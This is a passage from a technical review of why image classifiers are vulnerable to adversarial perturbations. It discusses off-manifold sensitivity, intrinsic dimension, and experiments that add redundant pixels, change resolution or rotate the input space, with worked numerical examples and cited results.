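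Their explanation is that a network trained on more data has more examples to separate. Some are images of different classes that lie close together along the directions that matter, so the network needs a steep slope between them. A network that ignores irrelevant variation applies the same steep slope along the whole boundary, which improves accuracy but also increases the response to any perturbation with a component in that direction. On this view, part of a network's sensitivity comes from what makes it accurate, which fits the predictive-feature account better than the leftover-slope idea.

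This seems to contradict Arora and colleagues, who associated good generalisation with low sensitivity to noise, but the two teams made different comparisons. Arora's team compared trained networks with untrained ones and true labels with shuffled ones, and measured sensitivity relative to the length of the activations. Petrini's team compared larger training sets with smaller ones, and measured sensitivity relative to the distance between images. A network can become much less sensitive to noise when it first learns real patterns, then somewhat more sensitive as it learns finer ones. Nobody has yet tested this with both measures on the same networks.

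A toy model in the same paper shows which directions a network can learn to ignore. Its inputs are Gaussian points in 30 dimensions, and only one coordinate determines the label. As a small fully connected network trains, its first-layer weights turn towards that coordinate, and the relative weight on the other 29 shrinks in proportion to 1/√P, where P is the number of training points. The training points vary along these 29 irrelevant directions, so the data provide evidence against using them. More data would provide no such evidence about the frozen weights that Melamed and colleagues analysed.

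### Landing on another image's representation

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) showed in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* that an adversarial image can have normal-looking representations even if it lies off the manifold in pixel space. They took a source photograph and an unrelated guide photograph, and searched for an image whose representation at a chosen layer was as close as possible to the guide's, while keeping every colour value within 10/255 of the source. The search did not use class labels.

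The main tests used CaffeNet, a relative of AlexNet, and its second-to-last fully connected layer, FC7. Across 100 random pairs of images, the network never assigned the perturbed image the source's label, and it assigned the guide's label in 95 cases. Five other networks assigned the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases. To people, the perturbed image looked like the source, with little or no trace of the guide in the image or in the perturbation.

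Sabour and colleagues checked whether the perturbed image's representation belonged among those of natural images. In CaffeNet, its three nearest neighbours were the same as the guide's in 71% of cases, and at least two of the three matched in 95%. They also fitted a flat surface through 15 natural representations near the guide and measured how well it accounted for the perturbed image. Another test, which does not require a flat surface, compared the directions to the perturbed image's neighbours with those from the guide. In both tests, the perturbed images looked like ordinary members of the neighbourhood.

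If two photographs differ by about 0.3 per colour value, a change of at most 10/255 covers at most 13% of the distance between them. At FC7, most of the perturbed images were closer to the guide than to the source, so their representations had moved at least half the distance between the two. This requires a gain of roughly 4 or more, sustained over the whole length of the perturbation.

This is possible because FC7 has 4,096 units and the input has about 150,000 colour values. To first order, at least 97% of the input directions have no effect on FC7, so many different input changes produce the same change in the representation. One of them makes the source photograph resemble the guide, which requires a large change along the image manifold. The search finds a much smaller change made up of high-gain directions, most of which mean nothing to a human viewer.

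An input can therefore be off-manifold in pixel space and on-manifold at a later layer. A detector that checks for unusual activations at FC7 would be unlikely to detect such images. At lower layers the representations still resembled the source, so a detector that compares several layers might detect the mismatch between them.

The finding shows that an attack can succeed without activating features in unnatural combinations. It does not establish that ordinary attacks work this way, because Sabour and colleagues searched specifically for images whose representations fall among natural ones, and they describe the result as different in kind from attacks that aim only at the label. Ordinary attacks may still activate features in combinations that natural images rarely produce, as the interference account holds. Other networks also misclassified 54% of the perturbed images on average, but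 they usually did not assign the guide's label, so the match with the guide was largely specific to the network under attack.

### How many dimensions the images occupy

The ten-layer example assumes that natural images vary along 30 directions at every layer. Researchers estimate the actual number, the intrinsic dimension of the representations, from a finite sample of images. A common estimator, Two-NN, uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each image to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points locally fill k dimensions evenly, the average of ln(r₂/r₁) is 1/k. The second neighbour is typically 41% farther away than the first in two dimensions, but only 1.4% farther in 50.

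According to *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), almost all studies that estimate intrinsic dimension across a network's layers find that it rises in the early layers and falls in the later ones. *Prune and distill* (2022) reports a similar rise and fall along the visual areas of the rat brain, and repeats a conjecture that the pattern occurs in artificial networks because early layers discard simple properties such as brightness and contrast. The fall in the later layers can be steep. In *Statistics of Visual Responses to Object Stimuli* (2016), a method based on principal components gave estimates of 159, 62 and 50 dimensions for three successive late layers of a VGG network.

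The early rise cannot be a real increase in dimension, because convolutions and ReLUs can fold or flatten a surface but cannot add dimensions to it. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) explains how the dimension can appear to rise when it is estimated from a finite sample. If images vary enormously in one respect, such as overall brightness, the sampled points lie nearly along a line and the estimate is close to 1, however many smaller variations there are. A layer that reduces the brightness differences makes the smaller variations easier to detect, so the estimate goes up. On that paper's artificial data, the estimated dimension fell steadily from the first layer to the last.

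Intrinsic dimension describes only where natural images go, which is its main limitation for studying adversarial perturbations. In the ten-layer example it is 30 at every layer, which does not reveal the direction that has grown sixfold. Neighbouring photographs in CIFAR-10 are also usually much farther apart than the 0.30 an attack needs, so the distances between them carry little information about how the network behaves over so short a step. Petrini and colleagues further object that such measures, including the layer-by-layer estimates that Ansuini and colleagues published in 2019, do not identify which variations a network has stopped representing.

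Related work measures the dimension of the filters instead of the images. In *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied a two-layer convolutional network in which only the first layer was trainable. Their images consist of object patches, which come from a set of 2K perpendicular patterns (K for each of two classes), and background patches, which contain Gaussian noise perpendicular to all of these patterns. As the noise gets stronger, the stable rank of the data soon rises far above 2K, but they prove that the stable rank of the trained filters stays close to 2K over a much wider range of noise levels.

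The proof follows individual filters. For each pattern, the filter that most resembles it at initialisation grows in that direction, while the other filters stay small. The noise patches also push the filters, but only weakly, because they have no consistent relation to the label. The filters therefore end up barely responding to the noise directions, which fully explains why background noise fades in this small network.

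Zhang and colleagues reduced MNIST digits from two classes to 10, 20 or 30 principal components and surrounded each digit with a border of noise 14 pixels wide. For both the data and the filters, they counted the singular values larger than a hundredth of the largest one. As the noise level increased, the count for the data rose sharply, while the count for the filters stayed near the number of principal components. For CIFAR-10 they used the final representations of a ResNet-18 instead of the images, so the CIFAR-10 test does not show how filters respond to natural colour patches.

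The theorem also requires very small initial weights, so it does not cover networks that keep the leftover slope Melamed and colleagues described in directions away from the data. In this model, the noise occupies background patches, whereas an adversarial perturbation can alter the object itself.

A deep network could be fragile even if its filters had exactly the rank of the clean data, because rank is the number of directions and doesn't limit how much the network amplifies perturbations along them. In the ten-layer example, the stable rank of the Jacobian at the last layer is only 1.8. If perturbations along the one growing direction shrank as they do along the other 969, the stable rank would rise to 30 and the network would be far more robust.

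## Experiments that add redundant input dimensions

A network's off-manifold sensitivity could be left over from its random initialisation or come from faint patterns it learned. One way to find out is to add redundant input values, retrain the network, and see whether smaller perturbations now change the label. The new values add no information about the classes, so any extra fragility must come from the network's design or training.

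Wang, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *One Bit Matters*, studied a very small network that decides whether two binary inputs are equal. A third, irrelevant input connects to the network through two extra weights, which they set to every combination of −1, 0 and 1. With both weights at zero, the third input had no effect, and the network answered correctly for all eight possible inputs. Each of the other eight combinations produced four or six errors. Whether redundant inputs harm larger networks therefore depends on whether training removes their effect on the output.

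### Four ways to add dimensions

The simplest version of the test puts a border of one fixed colour around every image. Another replaces each pixel with a block of identical copies. A third compares the same photographs at several resolutions, though higher resolution adds real detail as well as redundancy. A fourth adds dimensions that contain only faint random noise unrelated to the class. The table lists the predictions of the simplest form of each account, with distances measured relative to the length of the image.

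| Added dimensions | Off-manifold | Predictive features | High dimension | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed border | More fragile, through weights on the border | No change | No change, since images do not vary there | No change if the layers keep their width |
| Copied pixels | More fragile, through differences between copies | No change | No change | No change if the layers keep their width |
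| Higher resolution | More fragile if the new detail is nearly redundant | More fragile if the detail contains faint class patterns | More fragile if images spread out over the new dimensions | More fragile if the detail adds features that must share directions |
| Faint noise | More fragile, but less so as the noise gets stronger | No change, apart from chance patterns in a finite training set | More fragile only if the noise spreads the images out widely | Little change |

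The most informative experiments add borders or copy pixels, because only the off-manifold account predicts that these changes will have a clear effect. Greater fragility at higher resolution is consistent with all of the accounts.

### Copied pixels in a linear classifier

A linear classifier with weights (3, 4) gives the two-pixel image (2, 1) a score of 3 · 2 + 4 · 1 = 10. The weights have length 5, so the image is 10 / 5 = 2 away from the decision boundary. Copying each pixel four times and spreading its weight evenly over the copies gives four weights of 0.75 and four of 1. The score is still 10, but the weights now have length 2.5, so the distance to the boundary doubles to 4. The image's length also doubles, from 2.24 to 4.47, so the distance relative to the image's length is unchanged.

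Gradient descent starting from zero would find these even weights, because the weights on identical inputs receive identical updates. If it starts from random weights, it still adds the same amount to the weights on all four copies of an input, so the initial differences between those weights remain. These differences cancel on real images, where the copies have equal values, but an attacker can give the copies different values. Suppose the differences form a vector of length 5. This vector is perpendicular to the even weights, so the full weight vector has length √(2.5² + 5²) = 5.59 and the boundary is only 1.79 away.

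The table extends the example to 64 copies per pixel. The leftover part stays at length 5, because standard initialisation gives a unit's weight vector about the same length however many inputs the unit has. For the L-infinity distances, the leftover weights are equal in size and alternate in sign. The last column shows the typical change in the score from random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel.

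| Classifier | L2 distance | L2 distance relative to image length | L-infinity distance | Effect of random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.00 | 89% | 1.43 | 0.50 |
| 4 copies, even weights | 4.00 | 89% | 1.43 | 0.25 |
| 4 copies, with leftover weights | 1.79 | 40% | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 64 copies, with leftover weights | 1.98 | 11% | 0.18 | 0.50 |

With 64 copies and leftover weights, the relative distance to the boundary shrinks by a factor of 8, the square root of 64, while random noise has the same effect as on the original image. Redundancy can therefore widen the gap between random and adversarial perturbations, but here it does so only through weights that the data never constrained.

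The same holds for nonlinear classifiers. Any classifier for small images also works on copied ones if it first averages each block of b by b pixels. Averaging shrinks a perturbation's L2 length by a factor of at least b, so the boundary is at least b times as far away, while the image is exactly b times as long. A robust classifier for the small images therefore gives one for the large images that is equally robust relative to image length. If a trained network becomes more fragile after copying, the added fragility is not an inevitable result of the larger task.

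The choice of norm can reverse the conclusion of such a test. A fixed L2 budget of 1.9 flips the example with 4 copies and leftover weights but not the one with 64, so enlarging the image seems to help. A fixed L-infinity budget of 0.5 flips the one with 64 copies and not the one with 4. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, recommend scaling the budget for an Lp norm as

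ε_p = ε_∞ d^(1/p),

which keeps the typical change per colour value the same at every image size. In the L2 norm, a budget of 0.5 on a 32 by 32 image then corresponds to 4.0 on a 256 by 256 image.

### Why gradients depend on image size

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that the effect of an attack on a linear unit grows in proportion to the number of inputs if the average weight magnitude stays fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that this magnitude shrinks as the number of inputs, d, grows, because standard initialisation gives each weight a variance inversely proportional to d. A typical weight therefore has a size of about 1/√d, and changing every input by ε in the worst direction changes the output by about ε · d · 1/√d = ε√d.

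They prove that the same scaling holds at initialisation for a wide range of deep networks. The gradient of a class score with respect to one colour value is a sum over all the paths from that value to the score, and each active path contributes the product of its weights. A weight into a unit with n inputs has variance 2/n, and a ReLU passes its input on about half the time, so each step of a path contributes a factor of 1/n to the expected square. The number of paths grows with the layer sizes, which cancels every factor except 1/d. Each entry of the gradient is therefore typically of size 1/√d, whatever the depth and width.

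As in the last row of the linear example, the gradient's L2 norm does not depend on image size, and the sum of its absolute entries, which determines the effect of an L-infinity attack, grows as √d. Because the L2 norm stays the same, random noise of a given strength per colour value changes the score by about the same amount at any image size.

The theorem covers stacks of convolutional and fully connected layers but not residual networks such as ResNet, which add a layer's input to its output. It also has an exception for average pooling, which replaces a group of neighbouring activations with their mean. The pooling weights are fixed at 1/a for a group of a values, much smaller than random weights would be, so each average-pooling layer shrinks the gradient by a factor of √a. If average pooling alone reduced the image to a single position, the dependence on image size would disappear at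 initialisation.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 networks for each type of pooling. Average pooling gave more robust networks than strided convolution (which skips positions) or max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each group), at nearly the same accuracy. But the benefit was smaller than predicted. After training, the average-pooling networks' gradients were about ten times as large as at initialisation, so training had undone much of the advantage.

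### CIFAR-10 images enlarged by copying

To see whether the size dependence persists after training, the same team enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying adjacent pixels. They trained a separate eight-layer convolutional network for each size and each strength of adversarial training. All the networks had the same number of parameters. The attack could change each colour value by at most 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of one brightness step.

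Enlarging an image also reduces the variation among the pixels that a convolutional filter covers. On a 256-pixel copy, an ordinary 3 by 3 filter lies entirely inside one 8 by 8 block at 56% of positions and reads nine identical values, so the network's first layer has much less structure to work with. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues added redundant inputs without this loss of structure by dilating the filters, which means spacing out the pixels that each filter reads. The spacing was 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels for the four sizes, so a filter covered the same part of the picture in each case.

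In ordinarily trained networks, the gradient's L1 norm on test images grew in proportion to √d, which is eight times as large for the largest images as for the smallest. The networks became more vulnerable as the norm grew. Accuracy on clean images was the same at all four sizes, so poorer learning of the task does not explain the increase in vulnerability.

Increasing the strength of adversarial training weakened this dependence and eventually removed it. Accuracy stayed almost the same at first, then began to fall at about the strength where the dependence had nearly gone. With adversarial training, networks had similar trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability at all image sizes, as if they had first shrunk the images back to 32 pixels. We would expect this from the averaging argument if the networks had been trained to ignore differences between copies.

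These results support the off-manifold account more directly than any of the pixel-space measurements, but frozen filter weights are unlikely to cause the extra slope. Each filter's spacing matches the size of the copied blocks, so away from the image's edges a first-layer filter receives the same values as in the original. Copying therefore creates no new combination of filter weights that the data leave unconstrained. At the largest size, the first layer in effect processes 64 interleaved versions of each picture. These versions are identical for a clean image, and the extra slope probably arises because the training images don't constrain how later layers respond when the versions differ.

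Even without adversarial training, the gradient on training images became smaller during training and stopped depending on image size, while on test images it increased and continued to scale as √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks return to their properties at initialisation on inputs away from the training points. Part of the difference may be due to confidence, which affects the gradient of the loss and is usually higher on training images.

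### Constant borders and the dimension gap

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, challenged the idea that leftover weights are the main problem. They argued that when a two-layer ReLU network trains until convergence, its weights keep growing and their direction approaches that of a weighted combination of training inputs. The frozen parts of the weights stay the same size, so they eventually become negligible by comparison. On this view, the vulnerability in the frozen-weights theorem results from stopping training early.

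Their own theorem gives another source of off-manifold slope. The data form k clusters, each with its own label, and the real signal has d dimensions inside a space of D dimensions. The difference g = D − d is the dimension gap. Each cluster also has a small random offset across all D dimensions, with variance τ² in each. After training, the network classifies typical new points correctly with high probability, but there is an off-manifold perturbation that changes the label and has an L2 length of order at most

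d / (c √(k g τ²)),

where c is the share of clusters that belong to the less common label.

The assumptions require τ² to shrink roughly as d/D. If it shrinks at exactly that rate, the bound on the L2 length is proportional to √(dD/g). This bound falls as the gap g widens, but with nine redundant dimensions for each real one, it is already within about 5% of its limit. The bound on the L-infinity size goes to zero, largely because an attack of roughly constant L2 length is spread over more coordinates.

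The off-manifold weights in this theorem are learned. Every member of a cluster shares the same offset, so the offset predicts the label, although it is faint in any single dimension. Haldar and colleagues describe the resulting weights as extra bias terms that carry none of the real signal. They could equally be called predictive but non-robust features, since the attack adds up the offsets of one class and subtracts those of the other. The added dimensions are not fully redundant in the sense of the copied-pixel test, and the theorem fits the predictive-feature account about as well as the off-manifold one. Because of the theorem's constants, its assumptions hold for two clusters only if d is at least in the tens of millions.

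In simulations with d = 100 and networks of 2,000 hidden units, unrestricted attacks moved further off the manifold as D increased. Random directions would too, because their expected on-manifold share is d/D. A more informative test was to shrink the initial weights to a hundredth of their usual size or add weight decay. Both changes helped slightly, but the networks remained about as vulnerable to off-manifold attacks, so leftover initial weights are evidently not the main cause of this vulnerability for data with these cluster offsets.

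The image experiments come closer to adding purely redundant dimensions. Haldar and colleagues put a grey border around MNIST digits, which leaves the distance between any two images unchanged. A border 3 pixels wide increases the input from 784 to 1,156 dimensions. They trained a small convolutional network on each version 30 times and attacked it. As the border widened, the L2 length an attack needed to lower accuracy fell and then levelled off. L-infinity attacks also became more effective, and the same happened with Fashion-MNIST.

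A constant border contains no information about the class, so the accounts based on predictive features or high-dimensional data do not predict this result. The dimension-gap theorem doesn't explain it well either. Estimates of MNIST's intrinsic dimension range from about 13 to 38, so the L2 bound is already within about 3% of its plateau before padding, and the border adds no cluster offsets.

The network's architecture is a more likely explanation. Its two convolutional layers feed into a fully connected layer with separate weights for each position. A border 10 pixels wide would add 95 positions with 32 channels each, or 3,040 new inputs to every unit in that layer. Most of these inputs would have the same value for every image. Training can change only one combination of the weights on such constant inputs, the one that acts as a bias, and leaves the other combinations as they were at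 initialisation. Repeating the test on the padded digits with smaller initial weights would show whether this is the cause.

### Photographs at different resolutions

Haldar and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks to distinguish dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at three resolutions. The networks trained for 20 epochs and reached about 99% accuracy. Averaged over 30 runs, accuracy under L-infinity attack was lower at higher resolution, while the estimated intrinsic dimension of the images hardly changed.

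| Image side | Input dimensions | Local principal components | Maximum likelihood | Two-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 12,288 | 12 | 20.9 | 28.9 |
| 128 pixels | 49,152 | 12 | 21.9 | 30.1 |
| 320 pixels | 307,200 | 12 | 22.8 | 31.3 |

They conclude that resolution can serve as a proxy for the dimension gap. However, the stable estimates do not prove that the extra pixels are redundant. All three methods use distances between neighbouring images, which depend mostly on large-scale differences, so fine texture could help distinguish the classes without affecting those distances much. Receptive fields also changed relative to image size, because ResNet-18's standard first-layer filters are 7 pixels wide, which is 11% of the width of the smallest images and 2% of the largest.

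Simon-Gabriel and colleagues shrank 256-pixel photographs from 12 groups of ImageNet classes and trained networks at each size. Vulnerability depended on size much as it had for the enlarged CIFAR-10 images. But higher resolution helped adversarially trained networks, which achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability on the original photographs than on the shrunken ones. Size had made no difference to this trade-off when images were enlarged by copying pixels.

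The high-dimension account has its own prediction about image size. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, considered classes spread over the cube of all possible colour values. Suppose a classifier assigns a class less than half of the cube. An image from that class is then either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of an adversarial example, with a probability of at least

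1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest density the class reaches anywhere in the cube. If the class fills the cube evenly, U = 1 and the probability at ε = 1 is already 99.3%. If it fills only a fraction 2^(−d) of the cube, U is at least 2^d, and the bound says nothing until the perturbation changes each colour value by about 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Shafahi's team also tested MNIST digits in which each pixel became a block of identical copies. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) call those findings inconclusive because the setting was so simple. Copying also violates the theorem's assumptions, because exact copies confine a class to a slice of the cube with zero volume, where the density has no upper bound.

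Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran a broader test on photographs. They reduced high-resolution images to a range of smaller sizes, keeping the subject matter the same, and trained various architectures on them, including some designed to be robust. As resolution increased, attacks needed less distortion to reach a given success rate. Attacks that had to produce a particular wrong label also became easier. They needed only slightly more distortion than attacks that could produce any wrong label, and this difference shrank as resolution increased.

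Their measurements also weaken the usual high-dimension explanation for this trend. As resolution rose, each class occupied an exponentially shrinking part of the space of possible images. Under that condition, the bound from Shafahi's team no longer rules out robust classifiers. Attacks still became easier, so something other than an even spread of images must be responsible. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say that they cannot tell from their results how much is due to the way high-dimensional geometry and data distributions interact, and how much to the properties of the networks.

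These experiments measure the size of an L2 perturbation as a mean squared error, ε²/d. By this measure, an attack whose L2 length stayed the same at every resolution would appear to get easier as the images grew. Mean squared error is a reasonable measure of visibility, but the decision boundary need not have moved closer in L2 distance when it falls.

### Why removing dimensions often fails

The evidence is mixed on whether removing redundant dimensions makes networks more robust, as it should if those dimensions cause fragility. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, acknowledge that it often does not, and cite two earlier studies in which reducing images to their principal components failed to improve robustness. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, however, training on the leading components moved the boundary farther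 away.

Removing components discards faint class patterns along with any redundancy, so it is also not the exact reverse of adding copies. If robustness does not improve, the remaining components may be sensitive enough to keep the classifier vulnerable.

Haldar and colleagues propose a different reason, based on how quickly networks learn. They redefine on-manifold directions as those with high variance and off-manifold directions as those with low variance, so an off-manifold direction may now contain useful information. Their example is a classifier that separates birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and distinguishes most of them, but the smallest birds have shorter wings than the largest insects. The presence of a beak varies much less, but it distinguishes the birds from the insects in these cases.

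Suppose wing length is centred so that most birds have positive values, and a beak counts as +1 and its absence as −1. A hummingbird might be at (−2, 1). A classifier with weights (1, 2.1) gives it a score of 0.1, which is correct, but the boundary is only 0.04 away. If the weight on the beak rises to 10, that distance grows to 0.80. Both classifiers can label every training example correctly, so accuracy doesn't measure the first one's fragility.

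Gradient descent is slow to increase the second weight. The curvature of the loss along a direction is roughly proportional to the variance of the data in that direction, and the direction with the most curvature limits the safe step size. With the largest safe step, the remaining error in a low-variance direction shrinks by a factor of about 1 − σ⊥²/σ∥² per step, where σ⊥² and σ∥² are the low and high variances. If the standard deviations differ by a factor of 100, halving the error takes about 6,900 steps. In Li's figures for CIFAR-10, the average variance of the first 300 components is about 1,200 times that of the last 2,272.

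Haldar and colleagues prove results of this kind for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks. If the high-variance features separate the classes on their own, training quickly reaches a good boundary. If the classes overlap in those features, the loss falls quickly to a threshold and then slowly. The slow phase gets longer as the variance in the low-variance directions shrinks. Removing those directions would not help, because the classifier needs them to separate the overlapping classes.

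In this argument, the network has learned too little from directions that contain information, whereas in the argument about frozen weights, it has too much slope in directions that contain none. Both involve low-variance directions and training that stops too soon, so the position of an adversarial perturbation among the principal components may not distinguish the two arguments.

Changing the training should distinguish the two explanations better. Second-order optimisers, such as Newton's method, use the loss's curvature to adjust the step in each direction, which removes the difference in speed. Haldar and colleagues report that both very long training and second-order optimisers made networks much more robust without adversarial training. The improvement from long training fits either explanation, because trained weights can also grow larger than frozen ones.

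However, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that long training had the opposite effect. On CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 pixels, test loss reached its minimum after roughly 50 epochs, and further training improved accuracy slightly but made the networks considerably more vulnerable. Batch normalisation may explain the disagreement. It rescales each layer's activations using statistics from the current batch of images, and Haldar and colleagues found that it hinders the gains from longer training. Simon-Gabriel's networks used it after every convolution, as many standard image classifiers do, so slow convergence alone is unlikely to explain why those classifiers are fragile.

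## Experiments that rotate the input space

Unlike copying pixels or adding borders, randomly rotating the input space keeps the number of input dimensions the same and changes only how image content lies on the pixel grid. Every image vector x becomes x′ = Qx, where Q is a random orthogonal matrix, the same for all training and test images. If image statistics alone determine the direction of adversarial perturbations, the perturbations should simply rotate with the images, but not if the fit between filters and the pixel grid also matters.

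### What a random rotation keeps and destroys

An orthogonal matrix Q satisfies QᵀQ = I, so (Qx) · (Qz) = x · z for any two images x and z. Multiplying images by Q therefore preserves L2 lengths, distances and angles. The principal components rotate with the images and keep their variances. No class information is lost, because multiplying by Qᵀ recovers the original image. Gaussian noise has the same distribution before and after the rotation.

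The rotation destroys the spatial arrangement of the pixels. Each value in a rotated CIFAR-10 image is a weighted sum of all 3,072 original colour values, so neighbouring positions are no more alike than distant ones. The rotation also scrambles spatial frequency, which is how rapidly a pattern alternates across the image. A smooth pattern contains only low frequencies, but its rotated version contains all frequencies and looks like static.

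Rotating the input space also changes the L-infinity size of a perturbation. A change of 1 in a single colour value spreads to every rotated value, the largest changing by only about 0.07, so a fair comparison needs L2 attacks. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) covers a separate robustness test, rotating the picture itself, which leaves neighbouring pixels next to each other.

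Training on rotated images is equivalent to training on the originals with a fixed mixing layer Q in front of the network. The experiment therefore changes the architecture as much as the data, so it needs a control that measures how rotation affects a network with no built-in assumptions about how pixels are arranged.

### The rotation lemma

A fully connected network provides that control because rotating the data makes no difference to it under common training methods, as *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) showed.

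A first-layer unit with weight vector w responds to an image x only through w · x. Suppose a second network trains on the rotated images Qx and starts with Qw in place of w. Since (Qw) · (Qx) = w · x, both networks have the same outputs and the same loss. The gradient for each first-layer weight vector is a combination of training inputs, so the second network's first-layer update is Q times the first network's, and their outputs stay the same at every step. Gaussian initial weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so Qw is as likely a starting point as w. Over random initialisations, a network trained on rotated images therefore has the same distribution of predictions as one trained on the originals.

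The argument holds for networks of any depth and width, and still holds with momentum, L2 regularisation and changing step sizes. It fails for the optimisers Adam and AdaGrad, which scale the step separately for each weight and so depend on the choice of axes. It also fails for penalties on the absolute size of the weights.

The same matching applies to perturbations. If the first network computes f(x), its partner computes f(Qᵀx′), and the partner's gradient at Qx is Q∇f(x). The shortest L2 perturbation therefore rotates with the data and keeps its length. If its length, or its direction relative to the images, changes only in convolutional networks, the change must come from their architecture.

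Melamed and colleagues used this symmetry to prove their theorem about frozen weights. The symmetry let them assume that the data subspace lies along the first coordinate axes, so the frozen weights are those on the remaining axes. The orientation of the data subspace therefore does not affect the off-manifold slope in their networks.

Li, Zhang and Arora considered Gaussian inputs with d coordinates, where the label depends on which half of the coordinates has the larger sum of squares. Any training method that is insensitive to rotation needs on the order of d² examples, because it has to learn every rotated version of the task equally well and specifying a rotation takes about d²/2 numbers. A suitable convolutional network needs a number of examples that does not grow with d. Its advantage comes from a layout that suits the unrotated task, so we should expect convolutional networks to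 lose accuracy on rotated photographs.

### A two-pixel example

Consider grey images with two pixels whose values are always equal. The images vary along (1, 1), and the off-manifold direction is (1, −1). A circular filter, which wraps around at the edges, applies the same weights a and b at both positions:

y₁ = ax₁ + bx₂ and y₂ = ax₂ + bx₁.

It multiplies (1, 1) by a + b and (1, −1) by a − b. With a = b = ½, it leaves the images unchanged and erases any off-manifold perturbation.

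A 45-degree rotation moves the images to the direction (0, 1) and the off-manifold direction to (1, 0). The filter turns (1, 0) into (a, b) and (0, 1) into (b, a). Both results have length √(a² + b²), so no choice of weights can suppress (1, 0) while keeping (0, 1). The lengths are equal because one vector is the other shifted by one position, and the filter uses the same weights at every position. A fully connected layer can suppress (1, 0) by giving the first pixel zero weight.

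To see the effect on robustness, suppose the network averages y₁ and y₂ and uses the sign of the result as the label. Its gradient always points along (1, 1). An original image at distance s from the origin is also s from the decision boundary, and the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary lies entirely on the manifold. After the rotation, the distance to the boundary is only s/√2, or 0.71s, and half of the perturbation's squared length is off-manifold. With 1,024 pixels, a rotation that put the images along a single pixel's axis would divide the distance to the boundary by 32.

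The same limit applies to a random rotation of a larger image. A circular filter multiplies each spatial frequency by its own factor, and the rotation spreads every direction almost evenly over all frequencies, so on-manifold and off-manifold directions have about the same gain whatever the filter weights. A whole network can avoid this limit, for example through nonlinear layers or a last layer with separate weights for each position, but experiments are needed to show how well training finds such solutions.

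### Reversing the frequencies of a dataset

*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, by Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), contains the closest experiment to a full rotation that also measured distances to the boundary. They wrote each image as a sum of cosine patterns, from smooth to finely alternating, and reversed the order of the coefficients, which swapped low and high frequencies. This orthogonal transformation preserves all distances and class information. They then trained new networks on the transformed images and looked for the shortest L2 perturbation within narrow frequency bands.

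On the original MNIST and ImageNet images, the boundary was close in low-frequency directions and far away in high-frequency ones. On the reversed images, this pattern was reversed, though not exactly. On CIFAR-10, the distances were fairly even across frequencies, so a reversal was hard to see. But it was clear in the perturbations made during adversarial training, which had mostly low frequencies for the original images and mostly high frequencies for the reversed ones.

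The perturbations therefore largely moved with the data, so a fixed architectural preference for one end of the spectrum cannot be the only cause of the pattern. The result fits the predictive-feature account well, because the patterns that distinguish the classes also moved to the other end.

But convolutional filters can handle reversal easily, because it turns each frequency into another single frequency, which a small filter can still pick out. A random rotation mixes all the frequencies together. In the two-pixel example, reversal swaps (1, 1) with (1, −1), and a filter with weights ½ and −½ then keeps the images and erases everything else. The accuracy figures show that reversal did little to disturb ordinary training.

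| Dataset and network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reversed | Accuracy under attack after adversarial training, original | The same, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 99.35% | 99.34% | 76.01% | 74.68% |
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 99.53% | 99.52% | 80.26% | 81.97% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 89.39% | 87.42% | 50.15% | 35.64% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.05% | 88.67% | 52.38% | 37.24% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 91.19% | 54.86% | 42.32% |
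| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 68.12% | 35.16% | – |

On CIFAR-10, reversal lowered the networks' ordinary accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, but it lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack by 13 to 15 points. The attacks had the same L2 budget with and without reversal, and stayed within the colour limits of the unreversed image. By the rotation lemma, a fully connected network trained normally would lose no accuracy on average. The larger loss under attack suggests that learning a robust classifier depends more on the fit between filters and layout than learning an accurate one does. However, Ortiz-Jiménez's team did not tune the training for the reversed images, so some of the loss may be avoidable. The ImageNet network was also trained for only 68 of the planned 90 epochs.

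They also tested whether a close boundary requires useful content in the data. They removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images by keeping only a 16 by 16 block of cosine coefficients, then trained a DenseNet-121 on them. The boundary moved far away in the high-frequency directions, and accuracy on the unfiltered test images was still 89.67%. Continuing to train an ordinary network on filtered images for a few epochs had a similar effect on the boundary.

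This result agrees with what Li, Cheng and colleagues found when they removed trailing principal components, and it is evidence against the simplest off-manifold account for the same reason. Weight decay may have helped remove leftover slope in the high-frequency directions. But networks trained on the original images used the same weight decay and still had a close decision boundary in those directions, so the slope must mostly have come from the images.

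### Directions that an architecture prefers

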